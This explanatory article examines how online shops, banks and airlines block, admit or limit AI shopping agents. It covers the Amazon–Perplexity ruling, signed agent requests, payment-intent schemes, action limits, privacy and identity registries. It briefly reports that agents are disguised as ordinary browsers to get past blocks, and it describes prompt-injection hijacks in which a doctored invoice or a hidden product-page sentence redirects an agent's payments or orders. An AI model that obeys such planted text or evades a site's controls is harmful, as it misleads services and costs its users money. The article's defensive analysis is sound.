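Other laws may still help Amazon. The panel wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it did not decide claims based on contract or harm to property. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A contract claim worked for LinkedIn against hiQ, a company that was copying its public profiles. LinkedIn failed to get the CFAA applied to hiQ, but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken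 LinkedIn's user agreement, according to Ropes & Gray.

Amazon's terms most clearly bind its own customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), asks what the ruling means for those customers, since it identifies them as the ones who access the site. Amazon could suspend the accounts of people who shop with Comet, but that would punish them for buying from Amazon.

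### The blocks of autumn 2026

Ten days after the court turned Amazon down, Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, which can fill a shopping basket and place the order. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant entirely. Meta had declined, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

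Amazon knew whose agent Muse was, so an identity credential would have added little. Many of the sites that Chen and colleagues tested, by contrast, were waiting for proof of an agent's origin. A credential helps an agent only if the service is willing to deal with the agent's operator.

In October the blocks spread beyond shops. The Verge reported on the 17th that JPMorgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab were keeping agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons, and that Delta Air Lines was stopping them from booking tickets. The review site Yelp was admitting only agents covered by its paid data licensing programme. Neely's summary of the report, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (2026), adds that users had run into new blocks at Cars.com and the rail company Amtrak. Chastain (2026), in *Major Banks Restrict AI Agents Amid Fears of Unauthorized Transactions*,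 also lists Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. In November United Airlines banned agents from booking flights out of concern that they could expose personal information or make purchases the customer did not intend, according to Delaware Public Media's *United Airlines bans AI bots from booking flights* (2026).

Some blocks are accidental. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes deliberate bans from cases where a site mistakes an agent for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони* (2026), Muse got stuck on Walmart's tests that check whether visitors are human, even though Walmart is one of Meta's partners. This was a false positive, because Walmart wanted the customer and nobody had set up the tests to stop Muse. The reports from Cars.com and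 Amtrak could be similar, since a customer usually sees the same error page whether the block is deliberate or accidental.

### Why some shops let agents in

Other companies have let agents in. Besides Walmart's partnership with Meta, Neely mentions that Google has been automatically enrolling merchants on Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, in a checkout for agents. Shopify merchants are therefore open to agents by default, while Amazon's block covers the sellers on its site. Among travel sites, Booking refuses agents and Expedia works with them, according to Huxiu's *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times.

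A shop's position in the market may explain much of this split. Suppose a shop makes $10 from a customer who orders by hand, including $4 from advertising and add-ons, and $6 from a customer whose agent ignores both. If the shop blocks agents and 80% of the affected customers come back to order by hand, it makes an average of $8 per customer, which is more than it would make by letting the agents in. If only 20% come back, it makes $2 and would be better off letting the agents in. The two policies earn the same when 60% come back.

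In the marketplace model, the value *v* of a harmless agent is minus $2 for the shop whose customers return, so exclusion is the most profitable response even if no agents are malicious. Amazon probably has more customers who would return than a small Shopify merchant does, so both could be acting sensibly with the same view of how dangerous agents are.

Agreements between large companies do little for unverified agents. Walmart's partnership with Meta, for example, doesn't help someone who runs a home-made assistant or one from a start-up unknown to Walmart. Websites could end up admitting only the agents of five or six big vendors.

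### The case for the services

Banks have the strongest case for blocking agents. On JPMorgan's October earnings call, finance chief Jeremy Barnum said some agents move money by using shared login credentials and reading account information off the screen. He called these methods unsafe, said the bank tries to block them, and warned that customers who share their credentials may be liable for what the agent does, InternetUA reports.

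Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a plumber $400, and the agent reads a doctored invoice and pays a thief. The bank sees the right password and a plausible payment, but the customer insists that they never approved it. A refund will fix a wrong grocery order, but the bank may never recover a transfer, and somebody has to bear the loss. When an agent logs in as the customer, the bank also loses its best evidence about who acted.

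Amazon makes a similar argument about data security. Kaba's letter says that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. It also cites press reports that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant to steal data or lead it through phishing scams. If a shop can't tell which visits come from the assistant, it can't watch for these attacks or shut off the affected sessions when a new one appears.

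Amazon's claim to control its service is broader. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*, Amazon compares agents to delivery firms and travel agents, which announce whom they are acting for and accept the other business's decision. Goldman has some sympathy for this because Amazon had made its wishes clear and server owners need the power to turn away hostile traffic. But he also expects owners to claim more power than they need whenever the law backs them, and he doesn't think the case has an easy answer.

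### The case for the customers

Perplexity argues that the assistant is the customer's tool and has the customer's permissions. It told the appeals court that a Comet user who visits Amazon is no more Perplexity than a Safari user is Apple. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief on Perplexity's side, objects to using computer crime laws against tools that automate people's access to their own information. It also says such tools help journalists and researchers study online platforms. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents news publishers, filed in support of Amazon.

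The comparison with Safari works well for ownership and less well for risk. Unlike an agent, Safari doesn't choose which kettle to buy, and a sentence hidden in a product page can't make it order ten. The customer's permission doesn't cover what a hijacked agent does in their name, and it can't commit the bank or the seller to absorbing the loss. But where the agent only reads the customer's own order history, there is little risk to anyone else, and the permission should count for a great deal.

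Competition is a stronger argument against Amazon in particular, because Amazon sells rival services. In May 2026 it put an assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Its "Buy for Me" feature buys goods for customers from other brands' websites, which is close to what Amazon forbids Muse to do on Amazon's site. EFF complains that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers who offer useful tools. The appeals court was also worried about this, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

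Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it. This is truer of customers who can't easily shop without an agent. Most people whose agent fails can open the site and order by hand in a few minutes, but a person with poor eyesight, or a tremor that makes a crowded checkout page hard to use, may have no good substitute. Nobody seems to have counted these customers, and they add very little to a shop's revenue, so the shop has little reason to consider them. A regulator could ask for an exception for people who rely on an agent as an accessibility aid, though the shop would then need a way to recognise them without making them prove a disability at every visit.

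### Blocking to protect revenue

An agent doesn't look at sponsored products, so Amazon could lose advertising revenue when customers shop through one. When Amazon sent its letter, SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that this potential loss, in the tens of billions of dollars, might matter more to the company than the quality of the shopping experience.

In *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots*, venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) estimates that advertising and extras such as seat upgrades, trip insurance and extended warranties bring in 12% to 20% of revenue at companies like Amazon and United, equal to 100% to 127% of their operating profit. The share can exceed 100% because the rest of the business barely covers its costs. If agents placed a tenth of a company's orders and bought no extras, the company could lose roughly 10% to 13% of its operating profit, assuming that extras cost almost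 nothing to supply and that those customers would otherwise have bought as many as anyone else.

Banks make money from customers who don't get round to moving their savings. According to Huxiu, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. If agents forced them to pay 1.5% on all of it, the cost would be about $24 billion a year. The banks would actually lose less than that, because companies and households keep much of this money at hand to pay bills. An agent that moves a customer's idle $10,000 to an account paying 1.5% earns the customer $150 a year and costs the bank about the same, but this loss is not the kind of harm that fraud causes.

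These figures show that the companies have a commercial motive, but not that their security concerns are a pretext. A bank can sincerely fear both stolen passwords and losing deposits. The companies' statements won't settle the matter, since a company with a commercial motive would also prefer to talk about safety. A company's response to an arrangement that removed the danger but still let customers use an agent would be more informative. A refusal would be some evidence of another motive, though not conclusive, because such arrangements cost money to build and few customers may use them yet.

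Yelp's rule is openly commercial, and Neely reads it as "a price list, not a principle". A price is more flexible than a ban, but who can pay it depends on how Yelp charges. If the fee were a flat $100,000 a year, for example, a company with a million users would pay 10 cents per user, while a hobbyist with one user would pay $100,000. A fee per request would be much fairer to small operators. Under either kind of fee, payment shows that an agent's operator has money and, presumably, a contract to lose, but it is otherwise little evidence of how the agent will behave.

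### Whether a restricted tier would have been enough

For United, it probably would. An agent can search for flights without logging in, so it has no stored personal information to expose. It also can't buy anything by mistake if the customer has to approve the payment on the airline's own page, where the customer would also see the seat upgrades. In the earlier example, if the company earns $9 on an order that the agent prepares and the customer completes, this arrangement beats exclusion unless more than 90% of blocked customers would have ordered by hand. The Verge reports that Delta stops agents' bookings. If agents can still search its flights, Delta already has something like this tier.

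Browsing without purchase would suit Amazon less well. It would deal with the complaints in Kaba's letter about prices and delivery, because the customer would see both before paying. An assistant that browses without logging in also couldn't pass on the customer's Amazon order history. But Amazon shows much of its advertising during the search, which the agent would take over, so a tier that met Amazon's stated concerns would do almost nothing about its advertising problem. In November 2025, according to Modern Retail (2025), Amazon told ChatGPT's page fetcher, which retrieves information to answer users' questions, to stay out. This fits the advertising concern but is only suggestive, because Amazon also has ordinary reasons to limit the copying of its pages.

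To create a restricted tier in which agents can view accounts but not make payments, a bank would have to issue each agent its own access, limited to viewing balances, and ask the customer to approve each transfer in the bank's app. A rule alone wouldn't be enough, because if the agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank can't tell them apart, and anyone who steals the password can do everything the customer can. These measures would answer Barnum's objection to shared credentials and most of his point about liability. A hijacked agent could still leak the balances, and a customer in a hurry might approve a payment to the wrong person. The bank could also still lose low-interest deposits, since the agent could find a better rate elsewhere and the customer could approve the transfer.

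For Yelp, free browsing would give away the product, because the reviews are what it sells.

All these tiers require agents to identify themselves as agents, which Perplexity refused to do at Amazon. Suppose a disguised assistant completes 70 of every 100 errands because the shop catches the other 30. If the shop blocks all assistants that identify themselves, the maker will keep the disguise. If the shop instead gives them a tier where customers confirm their own payments and 85 errands succeed, the maker does better by being honest. The March injunction would have pushed Perplexity towards honesty by making the disguise illegal. Since August, Amazon has had to rely more on what it offers agents that identify themselves, and so far it has offered Comet and Muse nothing.

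## Signed requests and limits on what any agent may do

A shop can give agents a separate tier only if it can recognise them, but a user-agent string is easy to fake. Web Bot Auth, which engineers at Cloudflare and Google are developing into an internet standard, adds a signature that is much harder to fake. Payment networks are adding evidence of what a cardholder allowed. But an agent that works inside its user's own browser may send no signature, so some recent advice is to limit what any visitor can do.

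### One signed request

Suppose a firm runs a shopping agent and owns the domain shopper.example. The firm generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its domain. Anyone can use the public key to check the firm's signatures, which only someone with the private key can produce.

When a customer sends the agent to look for phones, the agent signs its request to the marketplace. The signature covers at least the marketplace's domain name and the address of the firm's key directory, and it has an expiry time. The marketplace reads the directory's address from the request, fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, and uses the right key to check the signature. It can keep the key for later requests. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) designed these steps so that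 the two sides need no earlier relationship.

If the check succeeds, the marketplace knows that somebody with a key from shopper.example signed the request. It can then count, limit or block requests signed under that domain. The signature is good evidence of who operates the agent if the domain belongs to a well-known company, but with a newly registered domain it only lets the marketplace recognise the same party next time.

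Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature also doesn't cover the model, so an operator could switch models between two requests and both signatures would pass. An operator with a bad record can drop its domain and set up another, so a signed identity can still be a cheap pseudonym, an identity that is easy to discard and replace. The protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

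Signatures can also be copied. A signature that covers only the marketplace's domain name works for any page and any kind of request there until it expires, so somebody who copied it from the agent's request for a product page could attach it to an order. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for bot operators, suggests that a minute is often enough. Cloudflare also recommends including a single-use number in each signature, but it doesn't check whether the number has been used before. For an order, the marketplace could ask the agent for a fresh signature that covers the order's contents.

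A thief can use a stolen private key for longer because the protocol has no way to revoke one. The firm can delete the matching public key from its directory, but sites with a stored copy may keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh it. In the draft's sample directory, that could take a day.

Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. Meunier and Major published the current draft on 1 September 2026 through an Internet Engineering Task Force working group, which intends it for the standards track but can still change it. Cloudflare's guide, last updated a week earlier, follows older drafts. The September draft requires agents to send the directory's address in a new format, which the guide lists as a cause of failure, so an honest operator who followed the newest draft exactly would have failed Cloudflare's check.

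### What the large networks do by default

Many websites leave the checking to a company that filters their traffic, such as AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS (2025) announced in November 2025 that its filter would let AI agents through by default if their Web Bot Auth signatures were valid, at least for sites that use its content delivery network. According to AWS's documentation, the filter's rule for AI bots allows those with a valid signature but blocks those that have proved their origin in other ways, such as by a known network address. The filter labels invalid signatures, expired keys and unknown keys separately, so a site could treat an operator who forgot to renew a key more leniently than an agent using another's name.

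This default is close to the opposite of the policy at Amazon's own shop, which has blocked agents whose makers it knows.

Cloudflare, which serves more than 20% of web domains, has become stricter about agents that identify themselves. It used to admit every bot with its "Verified" status by default. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, a bot qualifies for this status if it identifies itself honestly, through a signature or an older method such as a published list of addresses, and doesn't abuse its access, for example by ignoring a site's crawling rules. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced in July 2026 that unverified bots would remain blocked by default, while Verified bots would be admitted or blocked according to the site's policy for their type.

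Cloudflare chose to block agents by default on pages that show ads, starting on 15 September for new domains. The block covers both Verified and unverified agents, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*. Existing free accounts would switch too unless their owners opted out, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. Lee and Becker justify the policy on the grounds that an ad shows the site's owner wanted a person to see the page. The policy protects revenue and has little to do with how dangerous an agent is, so a better signature won't get an agent past the block.

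Shared platforms complicate both companies' checks. When Cloudflare introduced a category for signed agents in 2025, its first members included ChatGPT's agent and Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that customers, not the platforms, direct these browsers. A Browserbase signature therefore covers careful and careless customers alike, and a site that blocks it because of one fraudster also blocks everyone else on the platform. For agents on its own platform, AWS adds a code for the customer's account, so a site can block that account alone. Cloudflare is experimenting with a field that names the party behind the platform.

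Meunier and Major argue that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender, but this becomes less true as signing spreads. In the marketplace example, 6.75% of the agents without a credential were malicious, which justifies more care but is well below the roughly 14% at which exclusion becomes the better choice. Many site owners probably never change their filter's settings, however, so their sites use the network's default.

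### Evidence of the cardholder's permission

Payment networks have started to supply part of what Web Bot Auth leaves out. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs a message saying it intends to look up or buy a particular product. The message can also include payment details and whether the customer already has an account with the shop. The shop, or the network that filters its traffic, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, VentureBeat reports. This check shows the shop that Visa has approved the agent, but the statement of intent comes from the agent itself, so it would be weak evidence if someone had hijacked the agent.

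Mastercard's scheme involves the customer more directly. Its Agent Pay service, launched in January 2026, gives the shop details of the customer's intent, including the contents of the basket, a spending limit and how long the permission lasts, according to Mastercard. In March, Mastercard and Google added Verifiable Intent, which PPC Land describes as linking the cardholder's identity, the instructions to the agent and the outcome in a single record. The FIDO Alliance says the customer must approve the purchase with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, before the agent can complete it.

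This helps in the case of the unknown agent that tried to order three phones from the marketplace. A busy parent could authorise up to $2,000 for phones until Friday, but a fraudster who had only a stolen card number should fail the biometric step. The record would also expose a hijacked agent that tried to order ten phones. The permission would not stop a doctored product page from steering the agent to a worse phone at the same price, because that purchase is within the limits. It does cap the customer's loss and give both sides evidence in a dispute.

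Mastercard released the specification and a first working version as open source, so small developers can study and build on it. Tools for using it with Agent Pay were planned but not yet available.

### When an agent looks like its user

Comet's assistant looked to Amazon like a person using Chrome, and many other agents will look like their users without deliberate disguise. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, notes that an agent may work through the customer's own browser, app or phone, so the service receives the same cookies and device signals as it would from the customer. Bot detection may sometimes spot the automation, but it can't establish what the customer allowed. Loosemore advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting.

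The briefing proposes three checks before an agent that declares itself can take any consequential action. The service first checks the operator's signature, under the rule "No signature, no entry". It then checks that the customer's permission covers this exact action and is still valid. Finally, it checks the request against its own limits. If the request passes all three checks, the service carries it out and sends the customer a receipt. Otherwise, it refuses and gives a reason.

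The service's own limits also apply when no agent identifies itself. They include a spending cap, a new confirmation request to the customer before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the action.

The signature rule alone would encourage agents to disguise themselves, as Amazon's blocks do, because an unsigned agent gains nothing by declaring itself. Until signing is easy and benefits the agent, for example through higher limits, most of the protection has to come from the limits on what any agent may do.

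If an agent controls the customer's phone, it may be able to press the confirmation button itself, so confirmation should require something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint. Customers also shouldn't have to confirm everything, because they will stop reading what they approve.

Limits on actions affect human customers too. Suppose the marketplace's 1,000 agents arrive alongside 20,000 people, and each person's order is also worth 1 unit. If an extra confirmation step made 1% of those people give up, the marketplace would lose 200 units, nearly two-thirds of the 313 it gained by quarantining agents. The step might also stop some human fraud, but the lost orders are a good reason to reserve it for unusual or irreversible actions.

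Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show how signed instructions, restricted payments and records might fit together, but he doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. Mistakes are harder to reverse there. An office can reinstate a benefits claim that an agent withdrew by mistake, but the family may already have missed the rent.

The checks also do little to limit the volume of requests. The briefing cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. Even if every objection came from a real homeowner who had given permission, the office would still have five times as many to answer.

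### Restricting the action instead of the visitor

Loosemore is mainly concerned with services that receive customers' agents. Reid and colleagues, at the Gradient Institute in Australia, consider what an organisation should do when its own agents deal with other people's. In their framework, published the same day as Loosemore's briefing, the available controls depend on how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, as a company does with its own. Several organisations may agree on rules, as a company and its suppliers can by contract. In an open environment, such as the public internet, no single authority governs the agents.

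An organisation has less control at each step. In an open environment it often can't inspect or discipline its counterparties, so it is prudent to treat them all as possibly hostile.

Reid and colleagues divide open environments into two settings. In the first, an organisation locks down what its own agent can do. In the second, general-purpose agents take part in "polycentric governance", where many bodies share governance and none is in charge. This second setting needs shared infrastructure to establish trust, such as key directories, payment networks' lists of approved agents, and registries that give new agents fewer rights. A company can restrict its own agent today, but it can't build all of this infrastructure alone.

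Suppose the marketplace has a customer service agent that can look up an order and refund up to $50 to the card that paid for it. A hostile visitor can waste the agent's time or trick it into a small refund, but can't persuade it to send $5,000 to a new account, because it has no way to do so. The refund system has to enforce the cap, because if the cap existed only in the agent's instructions, a clever visitor might talk the agent out of it.

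The marketplace then no longer has to decide which visitors to quarantine. It lets small refunds to the original card go through and holds larger ones, whether the request comes from a signed agent, a modified one, an agent that looks like its user, or the user. A fraudster gains nothing by returning under a new name, provided the refund limit is tied to something harder to replace than a name.

Because its scope is narrow, the service agent can't settle an unusual complaint, offer a discount to a loyal customer or negotiate with a supplier, and the marketplace may have to pay people to do those things. A narrow scope is probably still worthwhile for simple, frequent tasks.

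### A refund request under each approach

A customer's agent asks the marketplace to refund $120 for a pair of headphones that the customer is sending back.

With identity checks alone, the marketplace verifies the agent's signature, recognises the operator and immediately pays the full $120 to whichever card the agent names. It refuses agents without a valid signature. With action limits alone, the marketplace ignores who is asking. It pays $50 immediately and the other $70 when the carrier scans the returned parcel. Both payments go to the card that paid for the headphones, and the customer gets a receipt.

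| Who makes the request | Identity checks alone | Action limits alone |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customer with a signed agent | $120 at once | $50 at once, $70 after the scan |
| Honest customer with an unsigned agent | Refusal | $50 at once, $70 after the scan |
| Attacker who has hijacked a signed agent | $120 to the attacker's card | Nothing to the attacker, at most $50 to the customer's own card |
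| Dishonest customer with a signed agent who keeps the headphones | $120 lost | $50 lost, unless the marketplace can charge it back |

Identity checks help only the honest customer with a signed agent, who gets all the money a few days sooner. They don't protect against the hijacker or the dishonest customer, because both use a genuinely signed agent.

Action limits still allow small, repeated fraud. A dishonest customer who did this with 100 orders would take $5,000. The marketplace also needs to cap early refunds per card and per delivery address, because cards and addresses are harder to replace than a domain name.

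A signature is more useful when the size of the limit depends on it. Suppose refund requests have the same mix as the marketplace's agents, with 3 bad requests in every 600 that carry a credential and 27 in every 400 that don't. Paying the remaining $70 early would cost the marketplace an average of 35 cents per request from signed agents and about $4.70 per request from unsigned ones. It could reasonably pay signed agents in full at once and make the others wait for the scan, while still sending all refunds to the original card.

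Refunds suit this approach because a shop can cap, delay and sometimes reverse them. But if a hijacked agent reads out a customer's address and order history, the customer can learn of the leak from a receipt and still have no way to undo it. For requests for information, the marketplace has to limit what it shows or rely more on knowing who is asking.

### The privacy objection

Identifying agents can expose the people who use them. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) worries that services could link one person's activities across many sites. An agent's requests may also reveal more than browsing does. Visits to several airline websites suggest that someone is planning a trip, but an agent's instructions might reveal that the traveller has a medical condition, has little money and is going to a job interview without telling their employer.

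One reply is that a signature doesn't have to identify a person. Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to individuals and suggest keys that represent a company or a role. If a million customers use the same assistant, its signature reveals very little about any of them. But a hobbyist who runs an agent from a personal domain may be its only user, and then every signature points to the same person. The hobbyist has to choose between being recognisable everywhere and being unverified. Lee and Becker acknowledge that Cloudflare's system may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable". They suggest that companies explore private rate limiting, which resembles Mozilla's proposal for anonymous allowances.

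Another reply is to share less information. Flanagan points out that an agent can show it has authority for an action without revealing who gave it. The Paypers reports that Verifiable Intent includes selective disclosure, which is meant to limit each party to the information it needs, for example to investigate fraud or settle a dispute. A shop may need to know that a customer allowed a $300 purchase, but not the rest of the customer's instructions. This protects customers only if shops don't routinely ask for more than they need.

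In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) recommend ways to trace agents' identities and actions across time and systems, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. They also want authorisation to be revocable when an agent's behaviour changes. Flanagan accepts that determining liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. But data brokers could also use the records that allow investigators to follow an agent from an airline to a bank.

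If each service keeps its own receipts and only the operator can connect them to a customer, the services can't easily combine their records, but an investigator can still ask the operator to identify the customer after something goes wrong. This works only if the operator keeps good records and answers lawful requests, which a fraudster's operator will not do.

The objection matters less for the refund, because the marketplace already knows whose account and card are involved. It is stronger for reading a news article or a page about an illness, which people can often do without giving their name.

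## Registries that give new agents fewer rights

A blocked operator can return under a new domain, so a marketplace has reason to suspect every newcomer, even one with a valid signature. Several proposed registries try to fix this by making identities harder to replace, giving new identities fewer rights, or both.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much a community loses when its members can replace their names. In their model, a large group of players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, some players leave and newcomers take their places. Everyone can look up what a player has done under their current name, but any player can drop that name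 and take a new one for free.

Permanent names would make cooperation easy to sustain. The players could refuse to cooperate for one round with anyone who had just cheated, so a cheater would gain 1 now and usually lose 2 in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape the penalty. The group could threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single offence, but then one malicious player, or an honest one who made a mistake, would end cooperation for everybody.

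Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Newcomers cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them, and anyone who changes names becomes a newcomer again. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make changing names unprofitable. The average player then earns about 5% less than under full cooperation. If a quarter leave, the loss is about 14%.

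Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better than distrusting newcomers in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. They call this distrust "an inherent social cost of easy identity changes". Real communities already practised it. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and people who traded Magic cards online expected the person without a record to send their card first.

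The proof also implies that dues waste less when established members receive them. If newcomers instead play for low stakes until they have a record, they lose and nobody gains. This counts against a restricted tier, but the model keeps stakes fixed, so it leaves out the tier's main advantage of capping what a newcomer can steal.

### What a new identity has to cost

Suppose a cheat can take 200 units from the marketplace once its new agent finishes probation, and the marketplace then blocks that agent's identity. A new identity costs *e* units, and each period of probation costs 5. Replacing the blocked identity and completing *n* periods of probation therefore costs *e* + 5*n*, so cheating stops being profitable when that sum reaches 200. Probation has to last 40 periods if an identity costs 1 unit, but only 10 if it costs 150.

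Honest newcomers pay the same, 201 in the first case and 200 in the second, so a more expensive identity shortens the wait but barely lowers the total cost of entry. An honest operator who expects to earn 150 from the marketplace stays away in both cases.

The marketplace can reduce this burden by limiting how much a cheat can steal. If the limits on new agents rise so slowly that a cheat never gets more than 50, ten periods are enough even when an identity costs 1.

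A registry can also base identities on something honest operators already own, such as a suitable security chip in their computers. Their first identity is then free, and they pay only 50 for ten periods of probation. A cheat who has to buy another chip for 150 after each fraud pays 200, including probation. But the cheat's first chip is also free, so each cheat can still profit from one fraud.

Entry fees, like the $15 worth of items that Rust's premium servers require, have a different weakness, which is that a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating can keep poor players out. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, rich players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. A rich player gains one unit by cheating, so the fee has to exceed 100 units to deter them. No poor player would pay that much to join, because membership is worth only about 10 units over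 an average stay.

They preferred an identifier that nobody can replace. An issuer checks who a person is and certifies only one pseudonym for them in each community. A blind signature lets the issuer sign the pseudonym without seeing it, so the issuer knows that the person has one but not which it is. People can still take part without a certified pseudonym, but others will distrust them. Honest people who have one no longer need to pay dues, because a cheat can't come back with another.

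The issuer has to decide how broadly to define a community. A single pseudonym for every auction site would mean a fraudster's record on one site followed them to the others, but it would also let anyone connect an honest person's purchases across those sites.

### One identity per chip

*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) points out that agents meeting on the open internet have no common identity provider or reputation system. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a single worldwide registry in which a security chip can only ever back one identity.

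The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Such drafts are not standards, and they expire after six months unless the author replaces them. Drake's newest version, dated 27 October 2026, seeks experimental status, while his April version aimed for the standards track. Drake is also the contact for 1id.com, a company that enrolls agents, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

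To enroll an agent at the highest level, the operator contacts a registrar, one of several competing companies. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for the computer's security chip (TPM) and sends a secret that only that chip can decrypt. The chip uses the secret to prove that it has created a new signing key for the agent. The registrar then sends a fingerprint of the chip to the central registry, which refuses the request if the chip already backs another identity. Otherwise the agent receives a permanent identifier.

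Agents without such a chip can still enroll, but at a lower level.

| Tier | Where the agent's key is | What another identity requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A computer's TPM | Another computer or chip |
| Portable | A smart card or security token | Another card or token |
| Enclave | A protected part of a processor | Possibly just another key |
| Virtual | A cloud provider's protected storage | Another key from the provider |
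| Declared | Ordinary software | Another key, at almost no cost |

The tiers are based on how hard an identity is to replace, not on conduct. A fraudster with a new laptop can therefore qualify for the top tier, while a careful company that runs its agents in the cloud gets the virtual tier. The company could move up by buying a security token for each agent.

Each service, not the registry, decides what rights each tier carries. In the April version, Drake suggests that a financial service might accept only the top two tiers, while a public chat service accepts all five with different rate limits. A marketplace could use the tier to set the length of probation, such as 10 periods for an agent with a chip and 40 for one with a software key.

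A service should be careful with the enclave tier, because an enclave identity may be no harder to replace than a declared one. Some platforms offer no proof that a key is in protected hardware, and registrars may then accept a claim made by the operator's software. Drake acknowledges that a software key could pass this check.

Permanence also hurts honest operators. An operator who loses the only device tied to an identity permanently loses control of that identity and its good record. Drake intends this, because otherwise an attacker could take over somebody else's identity by claiming to have lost a device. Someone who buys a used computer can't enroll its chip at the top tier if a previous owner already did, which resembles the problem with Activision's device bans.

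### Cheap ratings and second-hand identities

In the April version, Drake expected software-only agents to earn a reputation over time through independent services. The best evidence on how such reputations work comes from ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on blockchains, which are shared public databases. Anyone can register an agent there, and other accounts can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

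| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with ratings only from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

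The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Where ratings appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, a single top rating was enough to raise the median agent's average above 90. On Base, such a rating cost about a quarter of a cent. Among agents whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received about $0.70.

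An attacker can ruin a reputation just as cheaply. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but one extreme rating could bring that average down to zero because the registry accepts numbers far outside the usual scale.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer's account and grouping reviewers with a common source. This evidence is good but imperfect, because unrelated people may get their first coins from the same exchange. The largest groups also reviewed long lists of agents with repeated scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than customers leaving reviews.

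Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study did not test whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score.

ERC-8004 warns that fake accounts can distort the raw average rating, which its designers never offered as a measure of trust. It expects outside services to filter the ratings. Xiong and colleagues reply that the reviewer-reputation systems needed for this filtering do not exist yet. They recommend that the registry use a median, cap each reviewer's influence and require evidence of a real transaction.

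Using a median and a cap would stop a single extreme rating from skewing an agent's score. Requiring a transaction would help less than it seems to, because an operator can hire its own agent, leave a positive review and get the money back, minus fees. The registry would also have to group accounts by who funds them, as the researchers suggest, but attackers would respond by funding their accounts from more sources.

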